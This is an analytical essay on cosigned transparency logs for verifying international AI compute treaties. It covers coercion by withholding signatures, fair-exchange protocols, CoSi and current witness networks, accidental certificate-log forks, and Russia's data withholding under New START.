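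The arbiter finds that A's key signed two irreconcilable versions, that C cosigned both, and that the evidence supports neither of A's explanations. It makes no finding on A's motive or on what the second version contained. It orders A to continue the version that reached the quorum, has E resume from the checkpoint for hour 498, and sends inspectors to examine the 1.4 million entries.

If the second checkpoint had come from B's own files, with no cosignature from another state, A's signature on it would have been just as valid. But A would have had no rejections from E to explain, and C would not have signed twice. The arbiter could not then have ruled out that B had made the checkpoint with a key stolen from A.

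## Strategic models of withholding signatures as coercion

B must produce two signed checkpoints to accuse A of a fork, but it can withhold its signature by doing nothing. Withholding gives B leverage only if A needs that signature to reach the quorum and the treaty imposes significant consequences on A for missing it; otherwise, A loses only a receipt.

The first condition may hold only some of the time, because under the 3-of-4 rule A needs B's signature only when C, D or E does not sign. If each of those three is online 99 per cent of the time and their outages are unrelated, at least one is offline about 3 per cent of the time, or roughly 260 hours a year. B can block a checkpoint only in those hours. A treaty that allows gaps of a day or two would remove most of these opportunities, since few outages last that long.

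### Three rules for a missing signature

The strictest rule stops A's AI work until the checkpoint reaches its quorum. This prevents a host that has rewritten its log from continuing its work, and it gives an honest host a strong reason to deliver checkpoints on time. But it also lets B stop an honest host whenever B's signature is needed to reach the quorum. A therefore has a motive to keep some computers outside the declared system, where B can't halt them, and doing so would defeat the purpose of the treaty.

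Under a milder rule, A keeps working but the parties presume it is in breach until it shows otherwise. B can no longer stop the work directly, but it gains a pretext for sanctions or for leaving the treaty, and a presumption of guilt can be hard to rebut. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it feared for its regime, while US intelligence attributed the lack of evidence to skilful concealment.

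The third rule records the refusal against B and lets A continue. B gains little by refusing, but A can stop sending checkpoints and claim that B won't sign them. If B is the only witness, A could spend a week on forbidden work, write a harmless version of the week's entries and then resume sending checkpoints. To protect its own record, B might also sign a checkpoint that failed a check, unless the treaty excuses such refusals.

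The last two rules differ mainly in who has to prove what happened. They work only if the innocent party can prove it.

### A stand-off between two hosts

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. Suppose A and B each host a log, each is the other's only witness, and a missing signature halts the host's work. A loses 10 for every day its work is halted. B demands a concession that would leave A 60 worse off and B 60 better off. If A refuses, B stops signing, A does the same in return, and both sides' work stays halted until one gives way.

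A loses work worth 10 on each day of a stand-off, so it would rather concede than endure more than six days. If B also loses work worth 10 a day, its losses exceed the value of the concession after the same six days, so its threat is weak. If B loses work worth only 2 a day, its threat is credible, because it would still gain from a stand-off of up to 30 days, far longer than A would hold out.

In general, if A loses a per day, B loses b per day and the concession is worth V to both, B's threat is credible for stand-offs that satisfy

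V/a < T < V/b

Such a T exists only if b is less than a. The size of the demand affects how long the stand-off must last, but not whether a suitable length exists. The model doesn't determine who wins, because A could still win by convincing B that it will never give in.

A can also leave the treaty. If A would lose 40 in total by leaving, it will not give up 60 to stay, so B can't extract more than 40. The value of the agreement to A therefore limits the coercion, although B may demand too much and destroy the agreement by mistake.

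B may also benefit from A's standstill itself. If each day of A's halt is worth 3 to B, and B loses only 2 from its own halt, B gains 1 a day from the stand-off and has no reason to end it even after A concedes. An equal rival would gain from the stand-off only if it valued A's standstill at more than 10 a day. A state that is far behind could therefore use the halt rule to slow the leader. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a laggard may welcome the early warning AI monitoring gives of its rival's progress, while a leader that expects a lasting advantage has little incentive to take part. A halt rule would make the leader even more reluctant.

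The model also assumes that A can halt B in return. If B hosts no log, it loses nothing by refusing to sign and can keep refusing indefinitely.

### Hold-up, hostages and vetoes

Economists call B's tactic hold-up. Before the treaty, A could have rejected B's terms and looked for another witness. Once A has built its data centres and legal duties around B's signature, B can ask for more. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) studied this kind of opportunism, which begins after the parties make a contract, as one of the costs of buying from other firms.

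Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, observed that credible threats and credible commitments both appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments. Commitments are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, while threats are one-sided attempts to gain an advantage. Two states whose logs depend on each other's signatures can use that dependence for either. If they have similar stakes, each state's AI work serves as a hostage for its good behaviour, but if one has much less at stake, its hostage is too small to restrain it.

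A bond could make up the difference. Suppose B deposits money with a neutral state and forfeits 8 for each day it refuses a valid checkpoint, while the treaty lets A refuse B's checkpoints in return without penalty. The result depends on who receives the forfeited money.

| Situation | A's daily loss | B's daily loss | A would rather concede than wait more than | B comes out ahead if A concedes within |
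|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 10 | 10 | 6 days | 6 days |
| B has less at stake | 10 | 2 | 6 days | 30 days |
| The same, and B forfeits 8 a day to a neutral fund | 10 | 10 | 6 days | 6 days |
| The same, and B forfeits 8 a day to A | 2 | 10 | 30 days | 6 days |

Paying A gives it the stronger position, but if the payment is larger than A's daily loss, A can profit by hiding a signature it has received. Under the rule that lets A keep working, any payment creates this incentive, so paying a neutral fund is safer.

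In political science, a veto player is an actor whose consent is necessary for a change. A veto usually preserves the status quo, as when a parliament rejects a bill and the old law stays in force. Under the halt rule, B can instead stop A's existing work by withholding consent, because the work can continue only if B signs again every hour. If the treaty lets work continue without B's signature, B cannot stop it by refusing to sign.

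Coe and Vaynman explain the rarity of arms control with a model in which one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit its new advantage than keep the deal. They prove that if monitoring gave no such advantage, a deal would always be possible. A cosigned log looks promising because its checkpoints reveal very little. But the power to stop a rival's AI work is also an advantage, so a halt rule might make the deal unsafe for A even if B learns nothing from the log.

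Their condition for deterring secret cheating can be written as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves by avoiding conflict and arming, G is what the cheat gains from success compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, G is 100, k is 1 and S is 20, monitoring deters cheating when τ is at least 38 per cent. Coe and Vaynman don't consider coercion by the monitoring state, but it would reduce the reward for complying. If the host expects to lose half of S to stand-offs and forced concessions, τ would have to rise to at least 88 per cent. If it expects to lose more than about 11 of the 20, even perfect monitoring would not deter cheating.

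An extension in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix gives similar results when both states can arm. However, monitoring in their model never raises a false alarm, and everyone sees immediately when a state closes itself to monitoring. A missing signature is more ambiguous, because an outsider can't tell whether A stopped sending checkpoints or B stopped signing them.

### When A says it sent the checkpoint and B says none came

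*Multi-Party Non-Repudiation* (Onieva, Zhou and Lopez) lists this among the typical disputes over electronic messages, along with a variant in which the recipient denies that the message came before a deadline. Protocols for such disputes give the recipient evidence of origin and the sender evidence of receipt, according to *An Intensive Survey of Fair Non-repudiation Protocols* (Kremer, Markowitch and Zhou, 2002). A's signature on a checkpoint is evidence of origin and B's cosignature is evidence of receipt, but B decides whether to provide that cosignature.

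The two states are in effect trading a checkpoint for a receipt. *Fair Exchange*, by Torabi Dashti and Mauw, calls this problem certified email. If A sends first, B can keep the checkpoint and stay silent, but if B first signs a blank receipt, A can keep it and send nothing. Even and Yacobi showed in 1980 that dividing the exchange into smaller steps doesn't help.

Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in a paper also called *Fair Exchange*, explain the proof. Suppose two parties who distrust each other have a protocol that always ends fairly without outside help. At some point one of them, A, receives the message that completes what it was owed. The other, B, distrusts A and would send that message only if it already had everything it was owed. B could therefore have stopped just before sending it and left A without all it was owed, so the protocol is not fair.

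Torabi Dashti and Mauw stress that this holds even if every message arrives within a known time, so a better communication line between the states would not solve the problem. On slower or less reliable lines, honest states can also end up in dispute. Pagnia and colleagues note that if delays have no limit, a waiting party can't tell a slow network from a partner that has stopped taking part. If messages can get lost, B may sign promptly but its cosignature may never reach A, which then records a refusal even though B's records show a signature. B can resend it, but no number of messages can make both sides certain that they agree.

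A could also receive B's cosignature and deny having it, to make it look as if B had refused to sign. B can protect itself by publishing every cosignature where other governments will see it.

The impossibility result in *On solving fair exchange and related distributed problems in Byzantine environments* applies whenever there is no identified participant that everyone trusts in advance. A treaty should therefore name a neutral state, D, as that participant before any dispute begins. A would send each checkpoint to D, which would give A a dated receipt and post the checkpoint where B can collect it. B would return its cosignature by the same route. If D has no checkpoint by the deadline, A is responsible for the gap, but if D has the checkpoint and no cosignature, B has to explain why it didn't sign.

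D still can't prove that B read the checkpoint. Onieva and colleagues caution that a delivery agent's evidence supports conclusions about delivery only under some assumption about the communication channel. Pagnia and colleagues note that only the recipient knows when an item really arrived. The treaty can avoid the question by treating a checkpoint as delivered when D posts it and requiring B to look for it, much as a court can treat a properly served notice as received.

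D needs to be available as well as honest. Pagnia and colleagues conjecture that when delays have no limit, a third party must at least keep its records through a crash and eventually answer every request. Eventual answers are not enough for a treaty with hourly deadlines, so D should have a backup.

To save D work, A and B could deal directly and call on D only if something goes wrong. Computer scientists call such protocols optimistic. *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* (Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) proves that in any fair and timely optimistic contract-signing protocol, a signer who waits to call the third party gives the other signer an advantage. If A waits in the hope that B will sign, B can use the time to decide whether completing the round suits it. Since A issues only one short checkpoint an hour, sending every one through D adds little work and avoids giving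 B this advantage.

Tamper-resistant modules offer a partial alternative. *Gracefully Degrading Fair Exchange with Security Modules* describes an algorithm for modules that trust one another but communicate through hosts that may drop their messages. It guarantees fairness only if most of the parties are honest, which can't be the case when one of two states cheats. In that case, the algorithm can still make an unfair result as unlikely as the parties want, but cutting the risk tenfold takes about ten times as many rounds of messages on average.

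### Telling coercion from other refusals

B may have a good reason not to sign. The neutral post office can show that B withheld a signature, and the other witnesses can help establish why.

| Reason for refusal | Likely evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Failed check | Neutral witnesses repeat the check and it fails again | No penalty for B, and A must supply a valid proof |
| Outage | B stops signing for every host and resumes without asking for anything | No penalty within a yearly allowance |
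| Protest | B announces that it objects to some other policy of A's | Unjustified refusal |
| Coercion | B refuses valid checkpoints until A meets a demand | Unjustified refusal |

A failed check is the easiest to confirm, provided A signs the whole request, including the proof. Otherwise A could send B a bad proof and D a good one, and B would appear to have invented the failure.

B could fake an outage that looks much like a real one by switching off its machine, refusing every host for a week and blaming a power cut. A yearly limit on downtime and a duty to keep a second machine elsewhere both restrict this. A might also cause an outage with a cyberattack and then complain that B refuses to sign, so the arbiter should let B present evidence of an attack before penalising it.

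Protest and coercion differ in motive, which may be hard to establish because B can state its demand in private. The arbiter can decide whether the refusal was justified without knowing the motive, because in either case B withheld its signature from a checkpoint that passed every check. A state that wants to protest can sign the checkpoint and publish its objection separately, which leaves the log intact.

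### Remedies and their abuse

If B withholds a signature, it should have to say which check failed, or report an outage, within a few hours. If it may give any reason it likes, it can keep finding new ones. Daley describes how opponents of a comprehensive nuclear test ban emphasised that a country could muffle an explosion inside a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. B could similarly ask for another month to study whether A's hash function is still secure. Accepting only failed checks and outages as reasons prevents this kind of delay. If B does find a new weakness, it can sign, publish the weakness and ask for an urgent review.

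A treaty could include a grace period that lets A work for 72 hours without a quorum, which would be enough time to repair most faults before anyone loses anything. B could exploit the limit by withholding its signature for 71 hours, signing once and starting again. In a 30-day month it would sign only 10 of the 720 hourly checkpoints without triggering a penalty. The limit should therefore apply to the total hours missed in a month.

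A host can abuse the same period to finish a forbidden training run. Daley notes that detecting a run after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. Under Mih's draft, entries after the last witnessed checkpoint have no more standing with outsiders than an unwitnessed log. A should therefore be allowed to continue only while it keeps posting checkpoints with D, so that it can't later rewrite the log entries for those hours. The period should also be shorter than any training run worth hiding.

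**Substitute witnesses.** Pagnia and colleagues call an item "generatable" if a trusted third party can produce it when the other side fails to deliver it. A treaty can make B's signature generatable by naming a neutral state to sign when B does not. In the model, a substitute that takes over after five days limits A's loss to 50, so A would not pay 60 to end the stand-off. If A may also keep working for the first three days, it loses only two days' work, or 20. B can still extract small concessions by threatening to withhold its signature, and it can do so repeatedly.

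A might welcome a substitute that is easier to influence than B, and could provoke a quarrel to get one. If B chose the substitute, it could pick a friendly state that would also refuse to sign. The parties should agree on an ordered list of substitutes when they sign the treaty, and B should get its place back once it resumes signing. Even a reliable substitute is a less credible witness than a rival.

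Suppose state A sends its checkpoints to rival state B through a neutral state, D. D could help A by backdating a late checkpoint, or help B by posting one late. A might also submit at the last minute to leave B no time to respond, which the treaty can prevent by starting B's deadline when D posts the checkpoint. Adding more neutral states reduces the reliance on D but can create contradictory rulings. For example, A might persuade D to record a round as complete while B gets another neutral state, E, to cancel it.

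Küpçü and Lysyanskaya prove in *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* that, for a broad class of protocols, several arbiters who don't communicate are no better than one in terms of trust. The result doesn't apply if the arbiters share a deadline on roughly synchronised clocks or can talk to each other. Governments can easily arrange both, so D and E should close each round at the same fixed time and confer before either rules on a dispute.

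**Suspension.** B could lose its place in the quorum after, say, ten days of unjustified refusals in a year. Daley recommends graduated consequences for breaches of an AI agreement, so a refuser could forfeit its bond before it faces suspension. A host would benefit from getting its most suspicious witness suspended, so only refusals that a neutral state has recorded should count. B should keep receiving every checkpoint after suspension, because it can detect a fork without a vote.

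B may even want to be suspended, because it could then stop cooperating and blame the treaty for excluding it. Suspension should therefore leave B's duties as a host in force. Suspending B under the 3-of-4 rule also leaves only three witnesses, all of whom must sign, so a single outage can block the log. In a bilateral treaty with B as the only witness, suspending B leaves nobody to sign unless the parties have already named a substitute.

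## Experiments and measurements from working witness networks

A rival that withholds its signature may blame a slow network or a broken machine. That excuse is less plausible if honest witnesses can sign quickly and reliably, and engineers have tested how quickly and reliably they sign on civilian systems. Certificate logs also provide about ten years of evidence on how often an honest host forks its log by accident.

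### CoSi's signing tree

Large-scale witness cosigning began with CoSi, a protocol that Syta, Ford and colleagues presented in 2016 in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. They wanted enough witnesses that someone who stole a signing key could not realistically steal all the other keys needed.

With thousands of witnesses, separate signatures take up a lot of space and time. CoSi combines them into one, using a signature scheme by Schnorr. Everyone knows a base G, and each witness has a secret number x and publishes X = Gˣ. One round has four steps:

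1. The host announces the round.
2. Each witness picks a random number v and returns Gᵛ. The host multiplies these values to get V.
3. The host hashes V together with the statement to get a number c, and sends c to the witnesses.
4. Each witness returns r = v − cx, and the host adds up the answers.

The signature consists of c and R, the sum of the answers. A reader multiplies the witnesses' public keys to get a joint key K, recovers V as Gᴿ × Kᶜ, and checks that hashing V with the statement gives c.

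Suppose there are two witnesses and G is 2. Calculations use remainders after division by 23, except those for the secret numbers and answers, which use remainders after division by 11. The witnesses' secrets are 3 and 5, so their public keys are 8 and 9 and the joint key is 3. Their random numbers are 4 and 6, which give 16 and 18, so V is 12. If c is 7, the witnesses answer 5 and 4, and R is 9. The reader calculates that 2⁹ × 3⁷ leaves a remainder of 12, which matches V.

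The host spreads the work by arranging the witnesses in a tree with itself at the root. Each witness combines its own values with those from the witnesses below it and passes a single result upwards. A witness can also check the answers it receives and identify any witness that sent a wrong one.

Combining witnesses' keys, unlike using separate signatures, lets a dishonest witness choose a public key that cancels out another witness's key and then sign for both. CoSi therefore requires every witness to prove that it knows the private key that matches its public key. Without this check, A's ally could make it look as if B had signed.

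If a witness is missing, the host leaves it out, restarts the round and records its absence in the signature. Readers can then see who did not sign and decide whether the remaining signatures are enough. This record would prove little between rivals, because the host draws up the tree and could leave B out on purpose. B could also force a restart by taking part in step 2 and dropping out before step 4. A variant of CoSi avoids the restart by letting the host subtract the missing witness's contribution.

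The designers tested CoSi with up to 33,825 witnesses, which were programs running on at most 32 physical machines. They added 200 milliseconds to every round trip between witnesses to imitate a worldwide network. With 8,192 witnesses, a round took slightly over two seconds on average and never more than three. Collecting separate signatures was faster for small groups but became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses.

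The combined signature is less than 100 bytes when nearly every witness signs, and at most about 64 bytes plus one bit per witness, or 1,088 bytes for 8,192 witnesses. Separate 64-byte signatures from that many witnesses would fill half a megabyte. Adding CoSi to an existing certificate log took 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's time.

These results show that the number of witnesses need not limit a treaty, since even one that included every country would have fewer than 200. But a single research team ran all the witnesses, so the experiment tested the system's technical performance, not governments' willingness to sign.

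### Witnesses outside one government's reach

CoSi's designers expected some witnesses to collude. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* suggests dividing witnesses into regions, such as Europe and the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries). Each region would have its own threshold, and a minimum number of regions would have to meet theirs, so a region with many witnesses could not outvote the others. As with alliances, though, three regions would be too few if a whole region might double-sign or refuse.

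The paper also considers witnesses that refuse to sign in order to extort something. In its example, a manufacturer's devices require many cosignatures to install an update automatically, but few or none if the owner installs it by hand. Witnesses would then gain little by refusing, and would risk a scandal and lawsuits. A treaty's grace period or substitute witness serves the same purpose as the manual update, but A can't rely on a lawsuit to restrain B.

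Bryan Ford, one of CoSi's designers, applied the idea to secret government orders in Freedom to Tinker's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* (2016). The FBI had publicly demanded that Apple write software to help it break into a dead attacker's iPhone, but Ford was more worried about secret orders. A government could secretly make a company sign a doctored update, which the target's phone would accept because the signature was genuine.

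Under Ford's proposal, the phone would also require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses in different jurisdictions, and Ford lists governments among the possible witnesses. The witnesses could not tell whether an update contained a back door, but they would notice two different updates with the same version number, or an update that the company had signed without distributing it widely. Ford considered existing certificate logs weaker protection because an attacker needed to coerce only one company that issues certificates and two that run logs. Many such companies were in the United States, within reach of a single government.

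Under a treaty, the host may be the government that gives the secret orders. Every witness that state A's courts or security services can compel therefore counts as A's ally, even a private company with a good reputation. The same applies to a neutral state's witness if its machine is in a data centre on A's territory.

### What deployed networks look like in 2026

Later witness networks collect separate signatures from a few witnesses instead of combining them as CoSi does. This suits a treaty better because the host needs only one exchange with each witness, and a witness that disappears can't invalidate the others' signatures.

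transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* traces the first significant network to OmniWitness, software from Google's TrustFabric team. Volunteers used it to witness several public logs, including Go's checksum database, Sigsum's log and a log of Android software. They had difficulty keeping the list of logs and the software itself up to date on every machine. The team then built the Armored Witness, a small dedicated device with open-source hardware and software, and placed 15 of them with custodians. The device's software updates go into a public log of their own, so a malicious update would at least leave a trace.

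A newer effort, witness-network.org, maintains shared lists of logs that need witnesses. Witness operators load these lists automatically, so log operators don't have to negotiate with each of them. Google, Geomys (which develops Sunlight, a program for running certificate logs) and IPng Networks (which runs such logs) all use the lists.

| Operator | Witnesses | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Google | One for development, one for staging | Best effort |
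| Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* | One for staging | Uptime monitoring, but no alerts to staff phones |
| IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* | One for testing, one for staging | Best effort, with support until December 2029 |
| transparency.dev | 15 Armored Witness devices | Custodians keep the devices, TrustFabric operates the network |

Operators use a staging system to test a service before putting it into production. In April 2026 Google was still preparing its production witness, and IPng Networks is building one with no launch date. Geomys warns that its witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs" because it runs the latest development version of the software. Sigsum listed two test logs and two test witnesses in 2024, and published its first acceptance rule for production use in 2026.

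The networks are less diverse than the number of machines suggests. Google's TrustFabric team is behind both the Armored Witness devices and Google's own witnesses, and the three companies that run Sigsum's witnesses share a parent. That leaves four organisations, which would be just enough for a 3-of-4 rule: Google, Geomys, IPng Networks and the parent of the Sigsum operators. IPng's witnesses also run software that originated with Google's team, so one flaw might affect both. The shared lists of logs are another weakness, since whoever maintains them could drop a log from several witnesses at once. A treaty should specify its own list and let no single party edit it.

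"Best effort" also does not specify how often a witness is offline, and the parties need that figure to set an allowance for outages. Each witness state should measure how often its own machine is offline for several months before the treaty takes effect. Otherwise the parties would have no record of normal outages to compare with a suspicious run of failures.

These witness operators have little reason to withhold a signature. They offer the service as a courtesy or to support a technology they helped to build, and a log's operator can look for another witness if one drops out. Treaty drafters can therefore use their record to help set technical deadlines, but not to estimate how often a rival would refuse to sign once it could gain something by refusing.

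### The load for an AI data centre

Suppose an AI data centre sends a checkpoint to nine witnesses every ten minutes. That makes 144 checkpoints and 1,296 cosignatures a day. The maximum length of a consistency proof depends on the size of the log. If the centre's agents produce 10,000 entries a second, the log will have about 3.2 trillion entries after ten years, and a consistency proof will need at most 43 hashes, or 1,376 bytes, by the formula of Laurie and colleagues. A log that grew 360 times more slowly, at 100,000 entries an hour, would need at most 35 hashes after ten years.

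Most of the remaining data are signatures. IPng Networks already publishes two public keys for each witness, one for the older Ed25519 signatures and one for ML-DSA, the newer quantum-resistant type. CoSi's combined signatures would not help, because a large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problem they depend on. If a checkpoint's text takes 200 bytes and the host uses the same type of signature as the witnesses, the load is as follows.

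| | Ed25519 (64 bytes) | ML-DSA (2,420 bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to each witness per round | 1,640 bytes | 3,996 bytes |
| Total traffic per day, nine witnesses | 2.2 MB | 8.3 MB |
| Archive of signed checkpoints per year | 44 MB | 1.3 GB |

Even the larger figures are trivial for a government. The witnesses could also serve many hosts at once. IPng Networks tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. If 50,000 data centres each sent a checkpoint every ten minutes, a witness would receive about 83 requests a second.

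Time is not a constraint either. By default, Google's Tessera log software makes a new checkpoint every 10 seconds and waits up to 5 seconds for witnesses, according to *append_lifecycle.go* in its Debian package. With the same 5-second wait, a host that makes a checkpoint every ten minutes could contact an unresponsive witness more than 100 times before the next one was due. A slow connection is therefore a poor explanation for B missing a whole round while its machine is answering other hosts.

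### Accidental forks in certificate logs

An honest host faces more danger from its own mistakes than from the load. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures of certificate logs from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In four cases, the log had signed contradictory checkpoints. One operator had reused its key for a test log, another had botched a recovery, and a third had connected a test system to two production logs.

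The third operator was the Chinese company TrustAsia. On 4 November 2020, one of its logs had about 454,600 entries when it signed a checkpoint for only 228,935. Two hours later it signed one for 455,962, and no proof could connect the two. *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2020) reported the conflict the same day, after Ayer's monitoring service had calculated a different root for the smaller size. Google's Chrome team confirmed the conflict a day later.

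TrustAsia said it had copied its production system for a stress test and a test machine had then connected to the real system by mistake. Kurt Roeckx, who had independently kept the log's checkpoints, found that the real log had passed 228,935 entries at about 02:30 UTC on 21 October. According to TrustAsia, the last timestamps in two other logs on the test system were from 02:32 that morning. The false checkpoint was therefore consistent with a copy made at about that time, which supported TrustAsia's account. Thirteen days after the first report, Chrome announced that it would retire the affected logs and invited the company to apply with a new one.

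Witnesses would have stopped this fork from spreading. Any witness that had signed the log at 454,589 entries would have refused to sign a checkpoint for 228,935, because a log can't shrink. But a rival that received the false checkpoint would still have had A's signature on it. Roeckx's records show no checkpoint from October for exactly 228,935 entries, so the rival might not have found two checkpoints of the same size to compare. An arbiter would then have recorded a failure to answer. With a padded log, the two checkpoints would probably have been the same size and proved a fork, and A's defence would have depended on the evidence about the copied system.

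### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

On 30 June 2021 Ayer's monitor downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert, and calculated a root that did not match the one DigiCert had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) traces the fault to entry 65,562,066. Ayer calculated the correct hash of that entry, then changed the bits of the hash one at a time. Changing one bit in the first byte produced the hash in the signed tree.

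To repair the log, DigiCert would have had to find an entry that matched the wrong hash, which is practically impossible, or sign a second root for the same size, which would have been a fork. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, O'Brien (2021) announced that Chrome would retire the log on 21 July. O'Brien found no evidence that DigiCert was to blame and thought a hardware fault or a cosmic ray might have changed the bit.

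A witness that saw only checkpoints could easily have missed this error, because later checkpoints could keep building on the same wrong hash. An inspector who asked to see the entry would have found that it didn't match the log, just as if the host had replaced an embarrassing record. Ayer's test can distinguish the two cases, because a replaced record's hash would differ from the original in about half of its 256 bits, and a host can't design a false record whose hash differs by only one. An arbiter should therefore try flipping each of the 256 bits before treating a mismatch as tampering.

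Other faults are harder to diagnose. In *get-sth inconsistent in nimbus2024 ?*, McGee (2024) noticed a log alternating between new checkpoints and much older ones, and suspected that its servers were out of sync. Old checkpoints like these are harmless if they are consistent with the newer ones. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) records that IPng retired a log after a software bug put wrong data into two of its entries in 2025. *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair* (Stradling, 2026) reports that a damaged index showed signs of corruption again after the operator rebuilt it. A host with a fault like that could use up a 48-hour repair period and need another soon afterwards.

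Errors can also go unnoticed for months. *Oak 2022*, an incident report on a Let's Encrypt log, describes a database repair in December 2021 that left a discrepancy in the data. Outsiders first pointed it out the following March, and the operator then found the cause within a day. An arbiter should therefore not treat a late discovery as proof of concealment, but a treaty that gave hosts immunity for old errors would encourage them to hide new ones.

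### How often an honest host would look guilty

Ayer's talk reports four forks in ten years but not the number of logs in operation, so the table gives a rough rate for each of three assumed average log counts.

| Average number of logs | Forks per log per year | Chance that one host has a fork in ten years | Forks expected among ten hosts in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 2 |
| 50 | 0.8% | 8% | 0.8 |
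| 100 | 0.4% | 4% | 0.4 |

States in a treaty with ten hosts should therefore expect roughly one accidental fork every five to 25 years, if they run their logs about as well as these operators did. Another eight of Ayer's failures involved lost, missing or inconsistent data. If all eight would also make a host look guilty, the rates triple. Ten more were outages or missed deadlines, which a rival could describe as a refusal to answer, and the last was a stolen key.

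All four forks had innocent causes, but that lends little support to a state's claim that its own fork was an accident. The operators had little to gain from a deliberate fork, and TrustAsia explained in detail within three days what had gone wrong. A military laboratory might be unable to publish such an explanation even if its fork was accidental.

Chrome treats accidental and intentional log misbehaviour alike because it can't distinguish them, as O'Brien (2020) explains in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*. It can do this because each certificate relies on more than one log, so the failure of one rarely affects anybody. A treaty can't simply retire a host's log, because a guilty host would welcome the chance to start again with a clean record. If each data centre kept its own log, one failure would at least leave the others intact, and the arbiter could let the host open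 a new log while inspectors examined the old one.

Ayer estimates that better design would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. One recommendation is a lock, already built into Sunlight, that detects a reused key and stops two machines from writing to the same log. Three of the four forks came from test systems that such a lock is meant to catch. If a treaty required one, such accidents would become rarer, and a host that blamed a test machine would have to explain why the lock had failed.

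## How states have withheld data in existing verification regimes

Rival governments may have much to gain by refusing to sign each other's logs, unlike the operators of civilian witness networks. No government is known to have cosigned a rival's log, so the closest evidence comes from arms control, where states have agreed to share data and then stopped. Russia did this under a nuclear treaty in 2023, Iran has withheld data from international inspectors since 2021, and several Russian radiation monitors stopped transmitting data after an accident in 2019.

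### Russia and New START

The New START treaty took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), each side could make 18 on-site inspections a year. They also had to exchange data on their forces twice a year, notify each other of changes to individual missiles and launchers, and meet in a joint commission at least twice a year.

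Russia withdrew its cooperation under New START in stages. Russia and the United States had agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. When the United States asked to resume in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites, saying that US visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out. The United States replied that the exemption clause was for specific problems at specific sites. In November, Russia called off a commission meeting in Cairo where the two sides were expected to discuss the dispute. Inspections never resumed, which left almost six years of the 15-year treaty without them.

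President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023. According to *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023), Putin said that Russia would not return until the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. The Russian Foreign Ministry stated the condition more loosely, as "general de-escalation". It also gave legal grounds, accusing the United States of removing more than 100 weapons from the treaty's count without proper verification and of helping Ukraine attack Russian bases covered by the treaty. Restoring the inspectors' access would not have met either of Putin's demands.

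On 28 February Russia stopped sending the data the treaty required. Fortune (2023) reported that the United States offered to keep sending its own, but Russia said it would not do the same. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), the United States withheld its half-yearly data on 30 March. On 1 June it also stopped its notifications, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and announced that it would not share flight data from missile tests. The United States described these steps as countermeasures, which international law permits in response to another state's breach if they are proportionate and reversible, and offered to undo them once Russia complied. It had still published its overall totals in May, so Russia had some of the information.

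Russia promised to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, and the United States continued to announce its own. A launch notice also protects the state that sends it, because an unexpected missile could look like an attack. Most of the notices that stopped had mainly helped the other side check compliance. A cosignature is more like those notices, because it benefits the host and third parties more than the witness that provides it.

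Retaliation did not get Russia to resume sharing data. Russia took part in none of the six half-yearly exchanges due between March 2023 and September 2025. It said it was keeping to the treaty's limits, but its last declaration, from September 2022, had listed 1,549 warheads, one below the maximum. The U.S. State Department expressed high confidence in its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but said Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

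The same report found Russia in violation on five counts, for refusing inspections, commission meetings, notifications, data updates and talks on missile-test data. The United States did not have to prove that Russia had any extra warheads to make these findings. A treaty on AI logs could likewise make an unjustified refusal a breach in itself. But the findings were one party's opinion. Russia claimed that the United States was in material breach, and the commission where they could have argued this no longer met.

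The United States could cope with the missing data partly because it had satellites and other intelligence. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, notes that the two countries would use such systems even without a treaty to verify. Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show what a data centre is computing, so a host that stopped sending checkpoints would leave its rivals with much less information.

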